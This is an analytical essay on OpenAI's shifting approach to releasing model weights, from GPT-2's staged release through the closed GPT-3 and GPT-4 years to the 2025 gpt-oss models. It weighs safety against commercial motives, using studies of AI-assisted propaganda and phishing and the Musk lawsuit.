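The Gradient also published a reply to Zhang, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), in which Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, argued that the main danger was astroturfing, or faking public support. Somebody had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission with fake comments against net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. Those comments were recognizable as fakes because their wording was nearly identical, but GPT-2 could write each one differently. The model drifted off topic over the length of a page, but this would not matter much in short comments.

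Zelikman also disputed the claim that GPT-2 was nothing special. On the LAMBADA benchmark, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 (lower is better), compared with 99 for the best earlier model and between about 1 and 2 for people. He accepted that OpenAI had achieved this with more data and computing power rather than a new design. That hardly matters to someone worried about misuse, except that the lack of a new design made GPT-2 easier for other well-funded groups to copy.

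He answered the Photoshop comparison by arguing that people can live without trusting photographs but not without trusting text. If readers knew that any commenter might be a machine, websites could protect them by making everyone prove their identity, but that would end anonymity. Readers could also protect themselves by listening only to people they already knew, but that would confine them to small circles of like-minded people. Zhang's position was fairly close to his. Zhang accepted that a short delay before releasing a deceptive technology might be wise, and asked OpenAI to commit to a date.

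Zelikman expected someone to rebuild the model within months, and admitted that governments and large companies, which had the most to gain from astroturfing, could build their own. Much of his case was therefore that researchers and lawmakers should practice setting rules on a model with limited consequences before a more harmful one arrived. Ryan Lowe, a researcher at McGill University, made the same point in *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), asking whether researchers should wait until their work did harm before deciding how to handle such work. This argument also persuaded Leahy.

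OpenAI had borrowed the idea for such a rule from computer security. It called its February decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure". *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* points out that security researchers use this term for the careful release of software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix, and only then publishes. The wait is useful because the flaw gets fixed, but nobody could fix the public's readiness to believe fluent prose. The closest equivalent was a reliable detector of machine-written text, which OpenAI still lacked when it released the full model.

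Other developers adopted the practice for a while. By August 2019, Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large GPT-2, the GROVER team was holding back its bigger versions, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, welcomed staged release as a way for defenders to stay ahead. But the restraint was voluntary and did not last the year. Other developers released larger models before OpenAI had finished its own four stages.

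### What happened to the feared misuse

When OpenAI released the full model, it predicted that people would be more likely to misuse text generators if the output became more reliable and coherent, and this happened with GPT-2's successors.

In May 2024 OpenAI's report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* described five covert influence campaigns that had used the company's models. They came from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel. Their operators used the models to write comments and articles, translate them and correct their grammar. OpenAI rated how far each campaign's messages had spread on a six-point scale. None scored above two, the rating for posts that appear on several websites but that real communities do not pick up.

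Some later campaigns were more successful. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and ran a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the operators' claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little notice.

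An official denial shows that a claim reached someone important, not that the public believed it. It is also hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed, since a fake research institute with real employees would be a serious deception even without any software. OpenAI could catch these operators because they used its servers, but it would have seen nothing if they had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

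Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) came closer to measuring the model's own contribution. They studied a website with ties to Russia before and after its operators began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and people in a survey experiment found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This is close to what OpenAI feared in 2019, that a model could let a few people do the work of many with no loss of quality.

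The models also became more persuasive. Kreps and colleagues had found that GPT-2's articles hardly changed readers' views on policy. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3 on more than 8,000 Americans, comparing its articles with real propaganda from Russian and Iranian campaigns. Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. These effects are large, but participants gave their opinions straight after reading, and outside an experiment most people would scroll past the article.

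The best test of AI phishing is small. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent emails to 101 volunteers. Generic phishing messages got 12% of recipients to click the link. Messages that human experts tailored to each person got 54% to click, as did messages from an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without help. Each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher figures could be off by nearly 20 points. The study therefore cannot show that the AI system equals human experts, but it does show that automated messages can work far better than generic ones. In *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), the security company Barracuda estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it caught in April 2025. That estimate does not show whether more people fell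 for spam.

OpenAI therefore correctly predicted what people would do with language models but misjudged when they would do it. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, who worked on the 2019 decision and later moved to the AI company Anthropic, comparing such forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing wrong. By 2024 Clark had grown wary of strict rules based on one confident forecast, though he still supported the 2019 post's call for governments to monitor what AI systems can do. By the time the misuse was well documented, OpenAI's concern had shifted to other risks. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

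### The argument over the record

In March 2025 OpenAI assessed its own caution over GPT-2 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which contrasts two views of progress. On the older view, artificial general intelligence would arrive in a sudden leap, so a developer could only prepare by treating existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and the post gives GPT-2 as the example. On the newer view, AI improves step by step, and the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment.

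Miles Brundage, who had helped plan the GPT-2 release and left OpenAI in 2024, objected at once. According to Nolan, he praised most of the post but said that it rewrote the history of GPT-2. He argued that OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared what it learned each time, which "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment. He also said that none of the caution had come from a belief in sudden leaps.

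The documents from 2019 support Brundage on that last point. In February OpenAI justified the decision by citing fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam, all possible with the model as it stood. It called GPT-2 a direct scale-up of an earlier model and expected its safety concerns to "grow over time". In August it again said that the problems of large models would grow. These statements suggest that OpenAI expected steady progress. Some of the staff may privately have believed in a leap, but they did not give that as a reason for the decision.

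OpenAI's newer account has some basis. The company was partly rehearsing for more powerful systems, and a rehearsal involves more caution than the immediate situation requires. But a developer can also rehearse for dangers that emerge gradually.

Brundage also overstated his own case. The February announcement contained no plan for staged release, which OpenAI presented as a policy only in May. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, defended the 2019 caution in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), arguing that iterative deployment lets a developer test for harm "while still being able to turn the damn thing off". A developer can do that when the model runs on its own servers, which is how OpenAI later released its models, but after each GPT-2 release OpenAI could only hold back the next size.

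Mowshowitz also quotes a slightly harsher version of OpenAI's post, in which the caution is "disproportionate" instead of "outsized", so the company seems to have reworded the sentence. Brundage was more concerned about the lesson OpenAI might draw than about the adjective. He feared that the post set up a burden of proof that would require staff to have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could slow a release. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from each release works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from one another.

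The lack of harm from GPT-2 cannot settle this dispute. A delay is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of serious misuse, *r* the share of the harm that the delay would prevent, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of the delay to everyone else. Suppose that *p* is 10%, *r* is one half and *H* is $20 million. The delay is then worth up to $1 million, even though there is a 90% chance that nothing would have gone wrong without it. A harmless release is also only weak evidence that the estimate of the risk was too high. Someone who initially considers a 10% risk and no risk equally likely should still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right after a harmless release.

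Critics need to show that OpenAI could have known better at the time, and the replications are better evidence of that than the absence of disasters after the release. In February 2019 nobody had measured how readers would react to the model, few people could have built it, and researchers could at least work with the small version. A delay of some months was therefore a reasonable precaution. From late August, anyone could download the Brown students' copy, so withholding the original gave the public almost no protection. OpenAI still held back the full model until November, by which time the delay served its experiment with staged release more than public safety.

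## Why did OpenAI keep its language models closed from 2020 to 2024?

OpenAI gave commercial and safety reasons, and in 2023 its chief scientist said that competition was the more important reason for the time being. In June 2020, seven months after publishing the last of GPT-2's weights, the company offered the successor, GPT-3, only through an API. It also kept GPT-4 closed in March 2023, and this time did not disclose how it had built the model.

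| Date | Reason that OpenAI or its staff gave | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Selling access helps pay for research | Commerce |
| June 2020 | Most people could not afford to run such large models | Practicality |
| June 2020 | An API lets OpenAI respond to misuse | Safety |
| March 2023 | Rivals would benefit from details of GPT-4 | Commerce |
| March 2023 | Large models have "safety implications" | Safety |
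| April 2023 | Competition is the reason now, and safety will be later | Commerce, then safety |
| March 2024 | The founders agreed in 2016 that OpenAI would become less open | Safety, in the original email |
| March 2024 | An API lets OpenAI cut off hackers who work for states | Safety |

### The three reasons of June 2020

*OpenAI API* (OpenAI, 2020), the post that launched the service, gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models. Sales would help pay for OpenAI's research, safety and policy work. Many of the models were also so large that only big companies could have run them, whereas small businesses could afford an API. Finally, because OpenAI could not predict how people would use the models, it said that widening access gradually "feels inherently safer" than publishing something it could not take back.

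OpenAI was right that few people could run GPT-3, but that did not justify withholding the weights. The model's 175 billion parameters fill 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with about 6 gigabytes for the largest GPT-2. OpenAI could have run an API for small businesses and also published the weights for the universities and companies that had the hardware. The difficulty of running GPT-3 also weakens the safety reason for withholding the weights. If only large organisations could run the model, the spammers and trolls who worried OpenAI in 2019 could not have used it unless someone rented them access.

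The safety reason had more substance, because OpenAI backed it with procedures. Developers had to pass a review before their applications went live. OpenAI asked them what the application did, who would use it, how open-ended it was and how they planned to deal with misuse. Open-endedness mattered because a program that produces unlimited text from any prompt is almost as useful to a spammer as the model itself, while one that drafts short replies for an employee to check is much less useful. OpenAI said it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing, which were similar to the misuses it had feared with GPT-2.

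Under this arrangement, academics who wanted to study GPT-3 had to apply to OpenAI, whereas anyone could study GPT-2's weights without asking. Tens of thousands applied, and OpenAI first gave access to what it called a very limited number, including the Middlebury group that had tested GPT-2 on extremist writing.

The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the company had once withheld its text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell the technology. The change was easy to mock, if slightly unfairly, because OpenAI had feared copies it could not control and was now selling access it could control. But OpenAI offered no test showing that GPT-3's weights would be dangerous in public, only the general argument that a release is irreversible.

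### How an API serves safety and revenue at once

A customer's software identifies itself with a secret key each time it sends a request to an API. The server checks the key, runs the model and counts the tokens. OpenAI uses that count to bill customers, and its staff can also use the records to notice, for example, that one account has written ten thousand political comments overnight. They can switch off the key of a customer who doesn't pay or who runs a fraud. If the model has a fault, the company can replace it for everybody, as it did with GPT-4o in 2025.

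Open weights remove all of these powers, including the power to charge well above the cost of running the model. Suppose a model costs $100 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. If only the developer can sell access, and it charges $2 per million tokens, it recovers the training cost after selling 100 trillion tokens. If the weights are public, a rival that paid nothing for the training can charge $1.10. If the developer matched that price, it would have to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even.

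A company that cared only about making money would therefore choose an API, as would one that cared only about preventing misuse, so OpenAI's choice in 2020 is very weak evidence of which motive was stronger. Better evidence would be cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions, or what senior staff said when asked directly.

### Investors and the Microsoft licence

By 2020 OpenAI had investors to repay. In March 2019, one month after it announced GPT-2, it had set up a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, inside the original non-profit. Its leaders had come to believe that they would need billions of dollars a year for computing, but the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk, one of its founders, and more than $90 million from other donors.

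Ilya Sutskever, another founder and then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the structure in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), a public interview dated 26 April 2023. He said it was much harder to raise money from donors, who get nothing back, than from investors. He compared a share in OpenAI to a bond, which pays a limited amount and then expires. If an investor put in $1 million with a 20-times cap, OpenAI would owe at most $20 million. Once it had paid everyone, it would become a non-profit again. He added that investors signed a document stating that OpenAI's duty was to its mission, and that they could lose everything if their interests conflicted with that mission.

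OpenAI published the three larger versions of GPT-2 after adopting this structure, so the structure alone did not close the models. But investors would be repaid only if the company earned money, so it needed something to sell. GPT-2 was too unreliable to be much of a product. GPT-3 was the first of OpenAI's language models that businesses would pay for, and the first whose weights it kept private.

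OpenAI was slow to update its official description of itself. Willison compared its yearly filings and found that in 2020 and 2021 it still called itself "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", although it was already selling access to cover its costs. The 2021 filing did, however, change OpenAI's stated goal from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. An organisation has less reason to publish its work if it plans to build a technology itself than if it wants to help others build it.

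In September 2020 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2019, licensed GPT-3 for its own products. Microsoft (2020) called the licence exclusive. In *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft*, OpenAI (2020) did not use that word and told developers they would keep their access to the API. Both statements can be true if other companies could send requests to the model but only Microsoft could build on the underlying technology.

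Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 would have been worth little if anyone could download the model. Neither company published the terms, but after September 2020 OpenAI would probably have needed Microsoft's agreement to release the weights, or at least would have damaged an important partnership by releasing them. In June OpenAI had described the API as a way to broaden access over time, but by the autumn Microsoft had a financial interest in how far access broadened.

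### GPT-4 and "We were wrong"

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the weights and published a technical report with no details of the model's size or design, the hardware, the amount of computing, the training data or the training method. OpenAI cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

Those details would help other developers more than criminals. A rival laboratory could use the number of parameters in GPT-4 to plan its own model, but the number would be useless to a fraudster. The safety argument for secrecy therefore has to be that it slows the spread of powerful AI by making each new model harder to copy. That argument is reasonable, but a company would keep the same details secret to protect its lead.

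The day after the launch, Sutskever defended the policy to The Verge (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*). He considered both competition and safety self-evident reasons, but said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". GPT-4 had taken almost the whole company a long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same. He expected safety to become a more important reason as models became more capable.

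Vincent also asked why OpenAI had abandoned its earlier openness. Sutskever replied, "Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that artificial general intelligence would one day be so powerful that publishing it would make no sense. He expected everyone to find this obvious within a few years, but less than two years later Altman said OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" for being closed.

Sutskever thus regretted openness because of future systems, but his main reason for closing GPT-4 was competition. At Stanford six weeks later, he distinguished these reasons more clearly. He first gave the argument that open models prevent a few companies from controlling a very powerful technology. He then cited the "near term commercial incentives" to stay closed and a longer-term danger, giving the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including the paperwork,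 hiring and experiments. He thought open-sourcing weaker models was good, but that open-sourcing models beyond some level of capability would be obviously irresponsible.

The interviewer, Ravi Belani, then asked whether OpenAI had actually closed its models for that reason or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said, adding that safety would become the reason later.

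This is the best evidence about motive from the period. Safety is the more flattering explanation, and Sutskever passed it over twice in six weeks. He was also close enough to the decisions to know the reasons for them. Still, he presented this explanation as his own view, and other leaders may have weighed the reasons differently. His example of a dangerous model was also very extreme, so he may not have been thinking about the spam and propaganda that OpenAI cited in 2020.

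Critics argued that secrecy carried safety risks too. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail if they don't know what data it was trained on, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have been trained in snow. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted OpenAI's right to keep business secrets but asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said OpenAI gave some academics access for that purpose. Such access lets researchers test what a model does, but usually doesn't let them examine the weights or find out what was in the training text.

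Some observers suspected that OpenAI also wanted to avoid lawsuits over copyrighted training text. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI kept its data secret because "training data is technology", and did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material. If legal risk was a motive, it would better explain why OpenAI kept its data secret than why it withheld the weights.

### The 2016 email

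Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In early 2024 he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, published on 5 March, OpenAI (2024) replied that he had known its mission did not require it to open-source artificial general intelligence. It quoted an email that Sutskever sent in January 2016, a few weeks after the company's launch, to which Musk had answered "Yup." Sutskever wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as the company approached its goal. He took the "Open" in the company's name to mean that everybody should share in the benefits of AI once it existed, and thought it "totally OK to not share the science".

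The email shows that two founders had considered closing the company's research long before GPT-3, but it is weaker evidence about why OpenAI did so. Sutskever was responding to an article which warned that open research could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI, so in 2016 the reason for secrecy was safety. OpenAI's quotation also left out the end of a sentence, where Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy" in the short and possibly medium term because it would help with recruitment. By 2023 OpenAI was famous and no longer needed openness to attract researchers, and secrecy served its commercial interest.

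The email also fits poorly with "We were wrong". If the founders had always planned to share early and close later, there was no mistake to correct. Sutskever may have meant that OpenAI had been too open in its early years, or that it should never have encouraged people to expect openness. The public had grounds to expect it. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with the state of California, contains the December 2015 certificate that founded the non-profit and committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". In the form, OpenAI also said that it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly.

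When the case came to trial in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The certificate is consistent with that, since the phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" don't commit OpenAI to open-sourcing everything. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, blamed a Microsoft deal that became known in 2022. He said it broke OpenAI's commitments and that one result was that OpenAI was no longer open source, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). The dates don't fit well, because OpenAI had already kept GPT-3 closed for two years by then.

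OpenAI removed the clause about open source from its certificate. According to a courtroom reporter's summary of OpenAI's closing argument, published in KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman said the reason was that openness would have sped up OpenAI's competitors. If the summary is accurate, his explanation agrees with what Sutskever said in 2023. KTVU dates the change to 2022, which may be wrong. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), an open letter opposing OpenAI's later restructuring, dates the amended articles to 23 April 2020, seven weeks before OpenAI launched the API. The earlier date would suggest that OpenAI's leaders had settled on a closed model before they explained the decision to the public.

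The trial did not resolve whether OpenAI had any obligation to be open. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits.

### CLIP, Whisper and the 2024 comment

OpenAI did publish some weights in these years, including those of its image model CLIP and speech model Whisper. OpenAI (2024) cited both as state-of-the-art in a March 2024 comment to the NTIA inquiry that led to the agency's July report on open weights.

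The exceptions show that OpenAI had no general objection to open weights. They don't clearly separate its safety motives from its commercial ones, because CLIP and Whisper were neither the models it worried about most nor the ones its business depended on. Neither could write a phishing email, but they were not harmless, since a government could use Whisper to transcribe thousands of intercepted phone calls. OpenAI called the models it kept behind an API "flagship" models, a term that describes their importance to the company rather than how dangerous they were.

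In the comment, OpenAI was much more favorable to open weights than Sutskever had been a year earlier. It wrote that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and APIs. It said open models help academics study the inner workings of AI and let people run and adapt models on their own devices. It also listed what other companies gained by publishing weights, including a better brand, easier recruitment and a community of developers who improve the companies' technology.

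OpenAI proposed that developers of models costing hundreds of millions of dollars or more test them for catastrophic risks before any release, open or closed. It wanted no such requirement for cheaper models. It added that testers of open-weight models should fine-tune them as an attacker might. If a model proved dangerous, OpenAI said, society might have to prepare before its release, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI followed part of this advice when it tested gpt-oss the next year.

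### Did any test support closure?

In the only published test that OpenAI cited in its comment, its staff studied whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and concluded that it posed "no significant marginal risk". According to OpenAI, the study included some testing of a modified model, so the result did not depend entirely on GPT-4's refusals. In a response to the same inquiry, Stanford HAI (2024) urged NTIA to judge open models by their marginal risk, the standard that the agency later adopted. By that standard, the test gave OpenAI no reason to withhold GPT-4. However, it covered only one danger, and finding no significant effect does not show that there is none.

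OpenAI had better evidence from its own servers. With Microsoft's help, it found hackers working for several states who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations, and it cut off their access. OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done this with open weights. The case proves that an API lets a developer detect and remove some skilled attackers, though not how much harm their removal prevented. Forum monitoring in 2019 had almost no chance of doing either.

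How much misuse a developer prevents by keeping a model's weights private depends on what people do after a ban. Suppose 100 groups want to use a model for fraud, and the developer catches and bans 30 of them. If 20 of the 30 switch to a downloadable model that is good enough, keeping the weights private has stopped only ten. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why governments were not using GPT for propaganda, Sutskever said he could imagine them trying open-source models instead. The published experiments on GPT-3's persuasiveness don't settle the matter, because they didn't measure how many propagandists an API would stop.

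Keeping a model closed brought less benefit as other developers published better models. In 2020 nobody could download anything close to GPT-3, so OpenAI's control over it probably gave some protection. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked online shortly before GPT-4 came out. By the end of 2023 anyone could download Mistral AI's Mixtral, so keeping the original GPT-3 private protected almost nobody. Withholding GPT-4 had more benefit because it was still ahead of the open models.

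In its 2024 comment, OpenAI recalled that it had published GPT-2 in full once it saw no significant misuse of the smaller versions. It also said that several years of running the API had taught it how people misused models at GPT-3's level. Following the example of GPT-2 would have meant publishing GPT-3 or explaining which findings were reasons not to, but OpenAI did neither. A three-year-old model can't have been worth much commercially by then, so the licence to Microsoft, legal caution or habit may have mattered more than any current estimate of the danger.

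OpenAI's safety policy did not require it to keep its models closed, either. In its Preparedness Framework, the company rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk, and promised not to deploy any model whose risk remained high or critical after safeguards. It told NTIA that the framework was also useful for judging open releases, and that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky". Under those ratings, the framework would apparently have allowed OpenAI to publish GPT-4's weights, as long as further fine-tuning did not raise the risk to high.

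## What led OpenAI to promise an open-weight model in 2025?

On 31 March 2025, a year after OpenAI had praised open weights to the American government, Altman promised a new open-weight language model within months. DeepSeek had published R1 in January, and Altman later said the spread of Chinese open models "loomed large" in the decision. OpenAI was still building the model when it made the promise, so tests of the finished model could affect whether OpenAI kept the promise but not its decision to make it.

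| Date in 2025 | What happened | Reason that OpenAI or Altman gave |
|---|---|---|
| January | DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 | not applicable |
| 31 January | Altman writes that OpenAI has been on the wrong side of history | His personal view |
| 18 February | Altman polls the public on which open model to make | To find out what would be useful |
| 13 March | OpenAI sends the White House its proposals for a national AI plan | Competition with China |
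| 31 March | Altman promises an open-weight reasoning model | Demand from developers; it "feels important to do" |
| 10 June | Altman postpones the release until later in the summer | An unexpected research result |
| 11 July | Altman postpones it again, with no new date | More safety tests |
| 23 July | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | not applicable |
| 5 August | OpenAI releases gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Access, research and American leadership |

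### DeepSeek and the "wrong side of history"

In late January, DeepSeek's chatbot passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, as Vice's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says They’ve ‘Been on the Wrong Side’* noted. Investors were alarmed, and Futurism's *For Altman's Eyes Only* put the tech market's losses at $1 trillion. Meta and Mistral AI had already released language models for free, but DeepSeek's R1 could reason through a problem in writing, an ability OpenAI had been selling as its newest advance.

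On 31 January, Altman and several colleagues took questions on Reddit, and someone asked about releasing model weights. Altman replied that OpenAI was discussing it, and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed "a different open source strategy" (Willison, 2025). He announced no plan, and added that some of his colleagues disagreed and that the matter was "not our current highest priority".

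Another user asked whether DeepSeek had changed Altman's plans. He called it "a very good model" and said that OpenAI would make better ones but keep "less of a lead than we did in previous years" (AFP, in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). TechCrunch (2025) later merged the two answers into one quotation, which makes the shrinking lead look like his reason for wanting more openness. He may well have connected the two, given what he said in August, but he did not do so in that session.

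Altman also discussed GPT-2 early that year in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He regretted some of the language OpenAI had used in 2019 and understood why people had seen it as "hype and fear-mongering". He said the model was probably safe, but his colleagues had not known that at the time. He defended their intentions in being cautious, though he rejected OpenAI's closed approach in the years that followed.

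On 18 February, Altman asked his followers on X which open model would be more useful: a fairly small one at the level of o3-mini, which would still need a graphics processor, or the best one that could run on a phone. The o3-mini option was ahead with about 12 hours of voting left, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman all but announces return to open source*. Eighteen days after the Reddit session, Altman was already treating a release as settled, or wanted the public to think so, since he did not ask whether OpenAI should release a model at all.

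The formal promise followed on Monday 31 March. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to launch its first ‘open-weights’ model since 2019* (2025) reported that OpenAI was still developing the model and had put a form on its website asking developers which open models they had used and what they wanted from the new one. OpenAI also planned to meet developers, first in San Francisco and then in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region.

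### Customers whom an API could not reach

OpenAI had plenty of users and money when it changed course and promised an open-weight model. *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that on the same day, the company announced a $40 billion funding round that valued it at $300 billion, and that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, up from 400 million a month earlier. But some businesses could not use OpenAI's API, however good the model behind it was.

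Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, said these customers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, control how quickly the models responded, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, gave Goldman the examples of a financial company that will not let customers' data leave its own systems and a manufacturer that wants AI in machines with no internet connection. Rao was not a neutral observer, since Databricks later became one of the companies hosting gpt-oss.

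Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on AI and its rules require 40% of the work to stay on its own computers. A company that sells only API access can compete for $600,000 of that budget. The bank will use another developer's open model for the rest, and if that developer also runs an API, it may win the whole contract. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester Research, made a similar argument to Goldman, pointing out that Google already had both kinds of model, Gemini on its servers and Gemma for download. To support such mixed use, OpenAI made gpt-oss compatible with the Responses API, the interface developers use for its paid models. Customers can move work between the free and paid models without rewriting much software.

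Neither Lightcap nor Rao put a figure on the business OpenAI was losing, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this pressure was. Banks also wanted to keep their data in-house in 2023, when OpenAI kept its language models closed, but by 2025 they could get a good model from another developer.

### Rival models and falling prices

Many developers had already chosen other companies' open models. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, start-ups were mostly building on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, while larger companies were more hesitant about Chinese models. Meta's Llama was the best-known American alternative, but the technology analyst Evans wrote in August that it had fallen too far behind. Large companies that wanted a strong American open model therefore had few good options, and OpenAI could reasonably hope to offer one.

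Rao thought that if OpenAI ignored these developers it would "lose a lot of influence, goodwill, and community innovation". A free model can bring influence because its users write tools for it and publish fine-tuned versions, which make it more attractive to other developers. OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), published on the day of the launch, made the same point by comparing open models to Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

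Altman seemed to enjoy the rivalry with Meta. Llama's licence restricted use by services with more than 700 million monthly users, which Goldman interpreted as a way to stop companies like OpenAI from building on Llama. Altman promised that OpenAI would not do "anything silly" like that.

Falling prices reduced the revenue OpenAI would give up by releasing an open-weight model. In its March proposals to the White House, the company estimated that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold every 12 months. As an example, it said that the price per token fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, far more than the roughly twentyfold fall that the tenfold rule would predict. If prices drop at anything like these rates, a developer can earn good money from its second-best model for only a short time, so it loses little by publishing it.

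Publishing its best model would have cost OpenAI much more. Rao told Goldman that OpenAI could not release a model that competed with its own paid ones, and he expected an open model that was big but not too big. His forecast was good, since OpenAI kept o3 and GPT-5 closed. According to Goldman, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, argued that OpenAI had also built the open models only from publicly known components. If so, competitors who studied the files would learn little about how OpenAI's better models worked.

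The release also made OpenAI's models available to Amazon's cloud customers. Until then, Microsoft had been the only big cloud company that could offer them, as Axios' *OpenAI's new models reshape the race with China* (2025) reported. David Brown, a vice president at Amazon's cloud business, which had a commercial interest in gpt-oss, estimated that it would deliver twice as much performance for the price as OpenAI's comparable o4 models and five times as much as DeepSeek's. The licence lets Amazon charge for the computing without paying OpenAI anything, so OpenAI mainly gained a place on the platform of Microsoft's biggest rival.

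### The case OpenAI made to Washington

OpenAI had argued for open models in Washington shortly before it promised one. On 13 March, Chris Lehane, its vice president for global affairs, sent proposals to the White House, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) wrote that America's lead over China "is not wide and is narrowing", and cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof. He rated R1 as at best equal to several American models and described DeepSeek as controlled by the Chinese state. He also warned against using DeepSeek's models, but the company competes directly with OpenAI, so his warnings deserve some caution.

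Lehane discussed open weights in the part about exports. He wanted the government to sort countries into three tiers, with allies and other countries committed to "democratic AI principles" in the first and China in the last. First-tier countries would get American chips easily, but Washington might require them to ban Chinese equipment and some Chinese models. Their developers would presumably need a substitute, and Lehane wrote that readily available open models would strengthen America's advantage. He called the choice between open and closed AI "a false choice" because the country needed both.

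He gave this only a few sentences. Much of the document was devoted to other requests, such as relief from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* accused OpenAI and Meta of using DeepSeek to justify policies they had wanted before it became well known. The accusation was partly about copyright, but it also applies to some extent to open weights. OpenAI had argued for them to NTIA a year earlier, but it did not act on that view with a language model until DeepSeek's success made inaction riskier.

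Goldman recalled that OpenAI had also once used China to justify keeping its models closed, partly by citing the risk that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own. In January OpenAI said it needed to work with the government to protect "the most capable models" from competitors. Lehane argued for both approaches in a LinkedIn post on 31 March, writing that open models would spread democratic principles while closed ones protected America's advantage and prevented misuse. Rao said the company was "definitely talking out of both sides."

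The two positions are compatible if a company publishes good models and keeps its best ones private, as OpenAI later did. But rivalry with China can justify either openness or secrecy, so it cannot by itself explain why OpenAI moved from secrecy to openness that spring. Another part of the explanation is that China had produced an open model people wanted to use.

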